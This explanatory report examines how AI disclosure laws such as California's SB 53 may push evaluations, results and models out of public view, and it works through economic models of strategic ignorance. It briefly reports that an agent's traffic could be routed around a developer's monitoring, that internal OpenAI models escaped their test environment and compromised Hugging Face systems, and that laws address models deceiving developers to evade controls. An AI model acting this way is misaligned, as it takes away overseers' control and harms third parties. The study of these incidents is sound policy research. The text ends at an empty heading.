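# How mandatory disclosure of AI evaluation results affects where testing and oversight take place

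## What does it mean for AI testing or oversight to move out of public view?

Mandatory disclosure of AI evaluation results means that a government requires AI developers to publish some of what they learn from testing their models. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have such laws. They apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, though each law defines the group differently. The laws also require these companies to report some findings to officials in confidence.

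Governments have long imposed disclosure requirements on polluters, hospitals, food makers and companies that sell shares. A long-standing concern is that a company that must publish its findings could test where the duty does not apply, and the public may end up with less information than the law's drafters intended. Displacement occurs when a disclosure duty causes testing, results, models or disputes to move to a less public channel. AI companies also keep many things quiet for reasons unrelated to any law, and those cases do not count as displacement.

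### What an AI evaluation is

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes tests both before and after release. Some evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that yield a score. In red-teaming, people or programs act as attackers and adapt to the model's responses. A second AI model often does the grading, and the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) describes this method as increasingly central to how organisations compare models.

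In April 2026, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two set-ups. In one, the model had to break into target systems and retrieve hidden "flags". It succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. In the other, it attacked a simulated company network where a full takeover takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. The model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22. But the network had no active defenders and no penalty for tripping alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

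That caveat is as much a part of the result as the 73%. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), makes a similar point. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival that answers 87 may be no better. ISED wants evaluators to publish the purpose, the method, the exact model and settings, the limitations and any conflict of interest along with the score. A result can therefore move partly out of public view if the score is published without the information readers need to interpret it.

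Developers evaluate their own models, and academics and government institutes evaluate them too, sometimes jointly. For a 2025 international exercise on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). Developers also bring in outsiders. In March 2026, one employee of the evaluation organisation METR spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the systems the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one flaw that METR found, in which changing a single software setting relabelled an agent's traffic and routed it around the monitoring entirely.

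In this report, a third-party evaluator is any organisation outside the developer that tests the developer's models or checks its claims. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses "third party" more narrowly, for people with no contract with the developer, and calls hired testers second parties. The broader definition is more practical here because deep access usually comes with a contract.

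### Who sees the result

A finding can reach four audiences:

- the developer alone;
- an evaluator under contract to the developer;
- a public authority that keeps it confidential;
- the public.

Developers know which safety problems came up in training and how their models did on internal tests, but Bengio and colleagues note that much of this information stays undisclosed.

An evaluator working under contract may not be free to publish everything it learns. In the summer of 2026, METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the company's internal models had escaped their test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They published a detailed account, but Charnock and colleagues report that the agreement let OpenAI redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the engagement's scope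 and terms. A contract can also limit publication to a statement that a review took place, which may reassure people who don't know what the reviewers found.

Confidential reporting means giving information to a public authority that does not publish it. Developers may do this voluntarily or because the law requires it. California's SB 53, for example, requires quarterly summaries of risk from models that developers use internally. Some of this information later becomes public. For instance, AISI has said publicly that in its internal evaluations, open-weight models from 2025, which anyone can download, trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months.

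The public is the widest audience and includes people officials would not think to brief. Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should often favour public disclosure because citizens, journalists, academics and civil society are often the first to spot harms from technology. They also accept that a government agency or a certified auditor is sometimes the right recipient.

Whether a test summary has moved out of public view depends on who saw it before. A summary that a developer used to publish on its website and now sends only to an agency has left public view. If nobody outside the company saw it before, sending it to the agency adds a reader without reducing public access.

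### Legitimate reasons to withhold detail

Publishing a test of weapons knowledge can reveal that knowledge, because the test may need detailed questions and answers on how to make a weapon or mount a cyberattack. Similarly, a full write-up of a successful jailbreak (a way of getting a model past its safeguards) would show attackers how to repeat it. ISED suggests that evaluators publish how they built and checked the dataset, perhaps with made-up examples, and send the dangerous parts only to the developer or to trusted government institutes.

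Leaked questions are also a common problem. Once a test is online, its questions can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they were trained on the questions. This is called data contamination. Developers can also use released questions to generate similar training material, so ISED thinks evaluators must withhold a large share of a test to reduce the risk much. In July 2026 the US standards agency NIST launched a programme that, according to PYMNTS in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, tests models on data they cannot have seen in advance.

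Trade secrets are another reason to keep some information from the public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of how a company splits its computing power between internal and public models, which could reveal its research strategy to competitors. The paper proposes publishing rounded or summary figures, sometimes after a short delay, and giving the details to regulators or to outsiders under a confidentiality agreement.

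Each of these reasons justifies withholding only part of an evaluation. If a question set is hazardous, for example, the developer can still publish the score. But developers can cite the same reasons to withhold material that is merely embarrassing, and readers cannot tell from a redaction (a passage removed from a published document) which kind of material was removed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that developers be allowed to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or third-party confidential material from outside reviewers' reports, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Charnock and colleagues would add a statement from the evaluator on whether the redactions affect the conclusions. That seems a sensible minimum, though it works only where there is an independent evaluator.

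### The parts of a disclosure duty, and the way out of each

A disclosure duty is a legal obligation to make specified information public. It has a trigger, required content, an audience, exemptions and a penalty, and a company can look for a way to avoid disclosure in any of them. Most examples come from older fields. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) studied eighteen such policies and found they were more likely to weaken over time than to improve.

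The trigger is the event or threshold that starts the duty to disclose. US rules on reporting toxic pollution at first exempted firms that used less than 10,000 pounds or produced less than 25,000 pounds of the listed chemicals in a year, so a firm near the threshold had a reason to stay under it. Some AI rules base the threshold on the computing power used to train a model. Developers can now improve performance by using more computing power when the model runs, which Bengio and colleagues think may undermine such thresholds. If the duty begins at public release, a developer can avoid it by not releasing the model.

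Content is what a company has to report, and in what units. The pollution rules required companies to report pounds of each chemical but not its toxicity, and let them choose among estimating methods. Some reported sudden drops after changing methods, without necessarily polluting less. According to research cited in *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013), when hospitals must disclose some aspects of patient safety and not others, risks may rise in the areas they don't have to report, or hospitals may discourage high-risk patients from coming in at all.

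When a law sends some information to the public and some only to an agency, findings can move out of public view by being classified as too sensitive to publish. A developer that makes this decision itself has an obvious reason to apply the label broadly.

Exemptions from disclosure rules tend to go to whoever lobbied for them. US nutrition labelling left out fast-food outlets and full-service restaurants, which accounted for about half of Americans' food spending, and the early pollution rules left out power plants and mines. The EU's AI Act exempts open-weight models from some transparency obligations unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

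A penalty for breaking disclosure rules deters only in proportion to the chance of getting caught. A false pollution report could cost a company $25,000 per violation, but Fung and colleagues found no systematic audit of the figures. The law requiring US labour unions to file financial reports carried significant penalties, but for years the Labor Department checked only a small percentage of the reports and imposed modest fines. Many unions filed late or incompletely.

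### What can move

Testing moves out of public view when a developer runs a test in-house that an outside evaluator would otherwise have run and written up, or when it commissions the test through its lawyers. The second route relies on legal privilege, which lets a client withhold certain communications and work done for legal advice from courts and opponents.

Evaluation results can move out of public view even if the testing doesn't change. For example, a developer can run the same evaluation but redact the findings or put them in a confidential filing.

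The model itself moves out of public view when the developer keeps it for internal deployment, meaning use inside the company without public release. This is probably the most consequential of the moves, because the model's later tests and accidents also happen inside the company. Developers use these models for substantial work; Charnock and colleagues list AI research, generating training data and evaluating other models among the tasks.

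A dispute with a customer, an employee or a regulator over an evaluation result moves out of public view when it goes to private arbitration or a confidential settlement and never reaches open court.

Information can also move out of view on a smaller scale, within a single company. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues warn that staff who know an evaluator can read the company's internal messages may take sensitive conversations elsewhere. They also note that sharing board minutes and incident reports may expose them to compelled disclosure, which gives the company a reason not to share them.

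### What looks like displacement and is not

Suppose a developer publishes the results of the same hacking test with every new model. After a disclosure duty takes effect, the next model's report omits the test. The company may still run it, but now under its lawyers' direction. This would be displacement if the duty caused the change.

A test's results may be missing from public view because nobody runs the test any more, since the company would have to publish them. This is deterred testing, and in one respect it is worse than keeping a result secret, because no whistleblower or court order can reveal a finding that does not exist. Alternatively, the company may have run the test and left out a result it had a duty to publish, which is non-compliance and a matter for whoever enforces the law. Or the law itself may assign that kind of finding to a confidential report. In that case the developer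 has complied, and any complaint about lost publicity belongs with the legislature that chose the channel.

The company may also have dropped the test because models became so good at it that the score was no longer informative. Outsiders can't distinguish this from the other explanations.

### What would show that a duty was the cause

Secrecy under a disclosure law is weak evidence that the law caused it. Major developers already kept much from the public before California's legislature passed SB 53 in 2025. Bommasani and colleagues report that in the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores these developers on what they make public, the average was 34% for training data, 31% for measures to reduce risk and 15% for the effects of models in use.

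Measuring the effect of a disclosure duty requires comparing what developers did under it with what the same developers would have done without it. Nobody can observe the latter, so researchers approximate the effect by taking the change among firms under the duty and subtracting the change among firms outside it over the same period. In a hypothetical case, covered developers published 20 test results per model before the law and 12 after, while exempt developers went from 20 to 15. The covered group's count fell by 8 but would probably have fallen by 5 anyway, so the estimated effect of the duty is a drop of 3. Researchers cannot tell from published documents whether those 3 tests moved somewhere private or stopped.

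The subtraction works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That is a strong assumption for AI because frontier developers are few, the laws pick them out because they differ from everyone else, and a company may apply one jurisdiction's rules to its publications worldwide, which would leave no unaffected group for comparison. Companies also react early. According to Weil and colleagues, some chemical companies cut their toxic emissions before the public or the press had responded to the newly required figures. Similarly, a developer that expects a law may change its practices before the law takes effect. A study that starts its "before" period too late would miss this.

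Clustering around a threshold can serve as evidence where no good comparison group exists. Fung and colleagues cite a study of company accounts by François Degeorge, Jayendu Patel and Richard Zeckhauser, who found that far more companies reported earnings of exactly zero than chance would produce, and almost none reported a small loss. The companies had adjusted their accounts to avoid showing investors a loss. An unusually large number of AI models just under a legal threshold would be suspicious for the same reason.

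To find out whether a disclosure duty has moved testing out of public view, researchers can use records the developer did not write for publication, such as evaluators' contracts, regulators' files or documents from a lawsuit. An internal memo that cancels an outside test and names the duty as the reason would settle the question for one company. A gap in a published report is not enough evidence on its own.

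## Why might a duty to publish results lead developers to test less?

Cancelling a test may make business sense for a company that would have to publish the result. In the 1980s, economists used models of sellers of ordinary goods to work out when it does. They started from an argument that disclosure laws are unnecessary because sellers will reveal what they know anyway.

### Why sellers might reveal bad news without a law

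*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100. The seller can put as little on the label as he likes, but he can't lie, because buyers can count the apples later. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, they conclude that a box with a blank label is empty. The seller therefore does best to print the true number, even when it is low.

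Competing sellers also end up disclosing. Those with the best products disclose first, buyers then think less of those who are still silent, and the next best disclose in turn, until only the worst have nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and can hide any of them but not misreport them. If buyers can detect that he is withholding something, they assume it is very unfavourable, so his best strategy is to report everything.

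Both arguments hold only if buyers know that the seller has the information. Otherwise, a blank label could just mean that the seller never counted the apples.

Unravelling also requires suspicious buyers, and real buyers are often too trusting. In laboratory experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, participants with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. According to Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is*, the other participants tended to overrate what was withheld. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), an experimental study of markets for AI systems, points out that AI suppliers can also highlight favourable benchmarks and under-report safety risks. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only 4 of 13 companies evaluated risks before release and reported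 the results at release. The other nine may have tested without reporting the results then, or not tested at all.

### Why a duty can make ignorance safe

In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) found what they call a paradox: a seller will decline to test and disclose only if the law requires it to publish whatever it finds.

A duty to publish changes what buyers infer when a seller discloses nothing. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller tested the product and disliked the result. If disclosure is mandatory and sellers obey the law, they have to publish bad results too, so buyers can infer that a silent seller did not test. Buyers then have no reason to think its product is worse than average, and the seller can skip testing without being suspected of hiding a bad result. This is known as strategic ignorance, and it is how mandatory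 disclosure deters testing.

Suppose customers will pay 100 for an AI model they know is safe and 40 for one they know is hazardous. One model in five is hazardous, and a test that shows whether a model is hazardous costs the developer 5. Customers who believe nobody has tested the model will pay 88 (80% of 100 plus 20% of 40).

Without a duty to publish, customers take silence as a sign of hazard and pay 40. A developer that tests sells at 100 if the result is good and at 40 if it is bad, for an average of 88. After the test's cost of 5, that leaves 83, which is more than the 40 it would get without testing, so it tests.

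The developer can't avoid this by saying that it never tested the model. If customers believed that and paid 88 for a model with no published result, the developer would earn more by testing in secret, publishing a good result and hiding a bad one. It would then receive 100 four times in five and 88 the rest of the time, an average of 92.6 after paying for the test. Customers can work this out too, so they don't believe the developer's claim.

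With a duty, a developer that stays silent earns 88 and one that tests still earns 83 on average. The developer stays ignorant.

So far, skipping the test has lost nothing useful, because the test would have cost 5 and changed only the price, with nobody acting on the hazard. Skipping it causes a loss when someone could act on the result. Suppose the developer can repair a hazardous model for 20 and restore its value to 100. A bad result then leaves it with 80 instead of 40. Testing under the duty brings in 96 on average before the cost of the test (80% of 100 plus 20% of 80), compared with 88 for staying silent, so the developer will pay for any test that costs less than 8.

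| Average earnings when a test costs 5 | Developer tests | Developer stays ignorant |
|---|---|---|
| No duty, fault cannot be repaired | 83 | 40 |
| Duty, fault cannot be repaired | 83 | 88 |
| Duty, fault can be repaired for 20 | 91 | 88 |

These prices leave out harm to people who aren't customers. Suppose a hazardous model, left unrepaired, also does 100 of damage to outsiders, and the test costs 12. Repairing the model costs 20 and saves 160 (60 of value to customers and 100 of damage), a gain of 140. Since this happens in one case out of five, the average gain to society is 28, well above the cost of the test. But the developer's own average gain is only 8, so it doesn't test. Many of the harms that worry AI regulators, such as a cyberattack on a third party, fall on people who aren't customers.

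### When some sellers have never tested

In the example, every developer can test cheaply and customers know it. Matthews and Postlewaite assumed that testing is free, as Polinsky and Shavell (2006) point out in their working paper *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. In the published version, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) assume instead that the cost of testing varies from firm to firm and that consumers can't see whether a firm has tested.

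Unravelling then stops partway. Some silent firms have bad results and others have none, so consumers value all of them less, but not as little as the worst. A firm with moderately bad results can stay silent and pass for one that never tested. Suppose half of the developers in the earlier example cannot test. Without a duty to publish, the silent group consists of these developers and the one in five of the others that found a hazard. Customers pay 80 for a model from this group, which is the average worth. A developer that tests gets 100 for a safe model and 80 for a hazardous one, or 91 on average after the cost of the test, while one that could test but doesn't gets 80. Developers that can test therefore do so, but those that find a hazard stay silent, and their customers pay 80 for a model worth 40.

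Polinsky and Shavell show that firms always have a stronger incentive to test when disclosure is voluntary. A firm that tests can then hide a bad result, and a firm that doesn't test suffers from consumers' suspicion. A duty to disclose removes both incentives. Firms in their model still have a reason to test, because knowing a product's risk lets them set a better price, but they usually capture only part of what the information is worth. When demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a firm under a duty captures exactly half, so it tests too little.

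Polinsky and Shavell conclude that society may do better under either mandatory or voluntary disclosure. Mandatory disclosure gives consumers all the information that firms have, but voluntary disclosure gives firms a reason to acquire more. They couldn't find a simple condition that determines which rule is better.

In this model, the benefit of voluntary disclosure comes entirely from good news. More firms test, more of them find that their products are safe, and consumers who would have held back buy. The extra bad news stays hidden, so someone who wants to know about dangerous AI models gains little. However, the model leaves out repairs prompted by testing, because firms in it choose how carefully to make a product before they learn how harmful it is. A developer that finds a fault and repairs it without publishing anything has still made its AI model safer, and a duty that deters the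 test would prevent the repair.

*The enforcement of mandatory disclosure rules* (2018) models a firm that may be caught and fined for concealing what it knows. In the model, stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages the firm from looking for information.

A seller can also run a test that reveals very little. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) studies sellers who don't know the quality of what they own and can choose which test to take. Simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate such a market, and a planner could get more information from it by raising the standard for a pass. An AI developer could similarly replace a test that measures how much a model helps an attacker with one that shows only whether that help stays under some limit, and the number of published tests would stay the same.

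### Whether society wants the extra tests

Even if a duty to publish reduces testing, the lost tests may not have been worth their cost. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure gives people too strong an incentive to acquire information, and that mandatory disclosure is desirable when sellers acquire it. Buyers may need the freedom to keep quiet, because a buyer who had to tell the owner what a property was worth would have little reason to find out.

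The repair example illustrates Shavell's result for sellers. Ignoring effects on outsiders, a test is worth 8 to society because one test in five leads to a repair worth 40. Under a duty to disclose, the developer tests if the cost is below 8, which is the best rule for society. Without a duty, it would pay 9 for the same test, partly to escape the suspicion that falls on silent sellers. According to the 2006 working paper, Shavell's conclusion comes from his assumption that sellers can charge buyers the full value of the product and so receive the whole benefit of testing.

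Few sellers can do that. Schweizer (2017), in *Incentives to Acquire Information under Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure*, lets the two sides bargain over the price. The excess testing that Shavell found occurs in many situations when the testing party has all the bargaining power, but not necessarily when it has less. If a developer must split the gain of 8 from a repair equally with its customer, it gets 4, so under a duty to publish it will refuse a test that costs 5.

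Schweizer also found that a duty leads to more testing than voluntary disclosure when the information directly benefits only the party that didn't acquire it, as when a developer's test reveals risks that only the customer would bear. Even then, the duty produces less testing than would be best for society. In an earlier discussion paper, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information as a Hold-up Problem* (2013), Schweizer proves this ranking for deals that wouldn't be worth making without the information.

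That condition suggests that a disclosure duty would be least likely to deter AI testing where customers refuse to buy untested models. If a hazardous model in the example instead cost the customer 900, as it might in a hospital, an untested model would be worth less than nothing on average, and nobody would buy it. A developer that tested could sell four models out of five at 100, earning an average of 75 per model after the cost of the test, so it would test with or without a duty to publish. The danger of strategic ignorance is greatest where customers are willing to buy an untested model, perhaps because most of the harm would fall on other people.

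### Can outsiders tell whether a developer has tested?

For most AI evaluations, outsiders can't tell whether a developer has run the test, which is the situation Polinsky and Shavell describe. Without a duty to publish, developers can therefore probably withhold bad results and arouse only modest suspicion.

Contracts with third-party evaluators can change this. Under one option that Charnock and colleagues consider, the developer could block the findings but not hide that the review took place, so readers would know it had withheld them. If readers then assumed the findings were bad, as the unravelling argument predicts, the developer would be under pressure to publish them or at least explain why it hadn't. That pressure would also give it a reason not to invite the evaluator.

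The argument that a duty to publish deters testing depends on officials having some chance of discovering that a bad result exists. Polinsky and Shavell assume that they do, because governments can issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath, while a private auditor can't reliably certify that a firm knows nothing. If officials have little chance of finding out, a developer can run the test and hide a bad result. Hiding it would break the law, and customers would again have reason to distrust developers that publish nothing.

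### Is testing itself required?

A duty to publish would not lead developers to test less if the law also required them to test. Matthews and Postlewaite discuss mandatory testing laws at the end of their paper, and Polinsky and Shavell accept that mandatory disclosure would be best if a government could perfectly control how much firms investigate. Real testing requirements are narrower than that. For example, US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test the brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for anyone heavier.

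California's SB 53 leaves developers a good deal of choice. In July 2025, when SB 53 was still a bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) observed that it set no particular standards and required developers to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) describes the enacted law as requiring developers to disclose their intentions, and contrasts it with SB 1047, an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed, that would have made audits mandatory.

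A duty to explain whether a company tests could lead to more testing or less. In the theory, a believable statement that nobody has tested the model lets the developer sell it at the price of an untested model. In practice, a frontier developer might find it embarrassing to announce that it hasn't checked whether its model can help someone build a weapon, especially if its competitors have checked theirs. The theoretical models don't include embarrassment, so they can't show which effect is larger.

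### Do developers need the tests anyway?

The strongest reason to doubt that publication duties greatly reduce AI testing overall is probably that developers will still run the tests they need to build their products. They have to measure what a model can do in order to improve it, and high scores also help them sell it, as *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* notes.

The same reasoning applies to some safety tests. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) model a developer that doesn't know how much harm its AI system will do and can try it on a limited group of users first. If an immediate full release looks too risky, the developer always does some testing, because the results help it decide whether to release the system later. But if it expects the harm to outsiders to be small enough, it skips the trial and releases to everyone. Guerreiro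 and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic about such harm than the rest of society, so some will skip trials that the public would want.

A duty to publish most strongly discourages tests that the developer doesn't need for engineering, that could produce bad news and that would lead to expensive repairs. Research on how a product affects its users may be an example. According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), commercial incentives may keep companies from thoroughly studying findings that could hurt adoption of their products or attract regulators' attention. Those incentives would exist without a disclosure law, but a duty to publish the findings would strengthen them.

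### Who pays when something goes wrong?

Polinsky and Shavell found that the disclosure rule makes no difference under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was. Consumers who expect full compensation don't care how risky the product is, so a firm loses no sales by revealing a bad result. It still has a reason to test, because it needs to know what its liability will cost. In the earlier case with 100 of damage to outsiders, the test would be worth 28 to a developer that had to compensate everyone, so it would pay 12 for it.

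Strict liability gives a developer enough reason to look for dangers only if the developer can pay for the harm they cause. The committee's analysis of SB 53 defined catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Few companies could pay for the damage from the worst of these, and no payment can compensate people who have died. A developer that expects to go bankrupt in a catastrophe would bear only part of the loss, so it has too little reason to look for the danger.

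Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it was careless. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, courts set the standard of care perfectly and every firm meets it, so nobody pays and the incentives to test are the same as with no liability. Real courts rely on evidence, and a test report can show that a company knew about a danger. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, describes companies burying investigation findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It reports evidence of this in cyber insurance and predicts the same for AI. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) warned that developers, evaluators and governments may suppress risk information if they have no legal protection for sharing it.

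Fear of lawsuits can reduce testing even where no law requires publication, and researchers could easily mistake this reduction for the effect of a disclosure duty. A duty may increase the fear, because potential plaintiffs could read the published test report.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same fear. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, and the paper argues that companies will keep following that advice until the law requires documentation. Once they must document their risks and outsiders can examine the records, they have a reason to manage those risks well. This doesn't really conflict with Matthews and Postlewaite's model, in which sellers must publish results only if they have them. A company that must write a risk assessment regardless of what it has found can't comply by staying ignorant, although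 it can still write a superficial one.

### Models built for AI

No formal model from 2025 or 2026 appears to address directly whether a duty to publish deters AI testing. Guerreiro and colleagues' model comes close, but its trial results are automatically public, so the developer never has to choose between testing in secret and not testing.

*Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) covers a different kind of evasion. An auditor examines a developer's system through statistics with noise added to protect the people in the data. The developer knows which statistics reveal least and can let failures collect in the areas those statistics cover, so its system may look better without being safer. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) presents a simulation of developers, evaluators and funders. It lists the EU, California and New York transparency laws as a case for studying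 whether forced disclosure would reduce the gaming of evaluations, but it doesn't run that case.

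## Which AI evaluation results must be published, and which may be filed in confidence?

California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish evaluation results mainly when they release a model. The developer must then post a summary of its risk tests on its website. If it uses the model only in-house, it sends a summary of the risks to a state office, which keeps the summary confidential. In the European Union, developers send most results to a regulator, even after release.

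### Which developers SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes operations the developer later uses for fine-tuning and other material changes. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

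Only large frontier developers must publish anything about their tests. Smaller frontier developers must publish a short notice at release listing the model's languages, output types, intended uses and similar facts. They must also report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause names only large developers. A well-funded new company with little revenue could therefore train a model as capable as any on the market and lawfully publish no test results.

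The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to the revenue threshold in a letter that appears in *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 11 analysis of the bill. They argued that coverage should depend on the model's risk rather than the company's size, and cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small company with an influential model.

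Outsiders may also struggle to tell which models exceed the computing threshold, because developers don't have to publish how much computing they used. SB 53 asks California's Department of Technology to recommend better definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department must consider, among other things, whether someone other than the developer could check that a model is covered.

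### What a large developer has to publish

A large developer must publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, uses third-party evaluators, protects unreleased models from theft and manages risks from internal use. The developer must follow its framework. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

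This rule lets outsiders notice some abandoned tests. A developer whose framework promises a particular test can't drop it without announcing the change or breaking the law. But the law sets no minimum level of detail, so a developer can write a framework that promises no particular test.

The second public document is the transparency report, which a developer must publish by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far third-party evaluators were involved and the other steps it took under its framework. It can publish all of this in a system card, the long technical document that many developers already issue with a new model.

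"Catastrophic risk" covers much less than people usually mean by AI safety. The danger has to be a foreseeable one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight;
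- by evading the control of its developer or user.

Tests for racial bias, privacy leaks or effects on users' mental health are therefore outside the duty, although a developer may publish them anyway.

The duty also covers only assessments that the developer conducts "pursuant to" its framework. If a research team runs an exploratory test that the framework doesn't mention, the developer can probably leave it out. But SB 53 separately forbids the developer from making a materially misleading statement about the risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

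### When a model counts as deployed

SB 53 counts a model as deployed when the developer makes it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Releasing a model to a few chosen customers therefore requires a transparency report, just as a public launch does.

A developer doesn't have to publish a report when it shares a model mainly so that someone can develop or evaluate it. Without this exception, letting an outside group test an unfinished model would mean having to publish a report immediately, which would give developers a strong reason not to invite the group. But the word "develop" leaves some room for argument, because a company that gives an early model to a business partner could call it joint development.

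The developer also has some control over when an update needs a new report. Its framework must explain how the developer decides whether a change is substantial, but the law doesn't set a test for this.

### What developers can redact

A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. Avoiding embarrassment is not a permitted ground, and neither is legal privilege as such. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the concerns that justify the redaction allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

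SB 53 doesn't require the developer to show the unredacted version to anyone. SB 1047, an earlier bill that was vetoed, would have let the state's Attorney General request unredacted copies. Under SB 53, the Attorney General could presumably seek them in a lawsuit, but would first need some reason to suspect a violation.

The trade groups thought that even requiring developers to justify redactions went too far. They wanted the law not to require confidential information at all, in which case developers would not have had to mark where they had left something out.

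### What goes to the state in confidence

A large developer must send the California Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Summaries are due every three months by default, but the developer can specify "another reasonable schedule" in writing without OES's approval.

OES must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets the public request state documents. SB 53 lets officials pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor and other agencies, but that provision doesn't mention the internal-use summaries. They aren't part of the annual report that OES must write, either.

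Some results may not have to appear in either the public report or the confidential summary. Suppose a large developer finds that an unreleased model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. The developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report until it deploys the model. It must send OES a summary if the finding is part of an assessment of risk from internal use, such as the risk that an employee misuses the model. If it was only assessing what customers might do with the model after release, it probably doesn't have to tell OES. The developer could then lawfully keep the result to itself until release, or permanently if it never releases the model.

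The wording "any assessment" also means that a developer with no assessment has nothing to summarise, so a developer could avoid disclosure by not testing. SB 53 limits this by requiring a developer's framework to cover internal use and requiring the developer to follow it, so the amount of testing depends on what the developer has promised in the framework.

### Incidents

Any frontier developer, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

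Very few test results will qualify. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true also counts. The remaining category is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer needn't report such deception in an evaluation designed to provoke it.

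SB 53 does not always require developers to report serious security failures during testing. If an incident like the OpenAI escape that METR and Redwood Research investigated hurts nobody and does no catastrophic damage, the developer must report it only if the model used deception against the developer.

Incident reports are also exempt from the Public Records Act. From January 2027, OES must give the legislature and the governor an annual report of anonymised, combined information on incidents. OES may let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead, even one that doesn't require them to send the reports to California.

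### Penalties and whistleblowers

A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden false statement, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. For a company with annual revenue above $500 million, the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of that revenue, so a developer with a very damaging result might well choose to pay the fine rather than publish the result.

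Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents can report serious dangers or violations to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, and the company may not retaliate. These reports are another confidential channel, as they too are exempt from records requests. The protection doesn't cover contractors. The committee's September analysis notes that this excludes outside red-teamers and auditors, even though they may know the test results well.

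### How internal-use assessments became confidential

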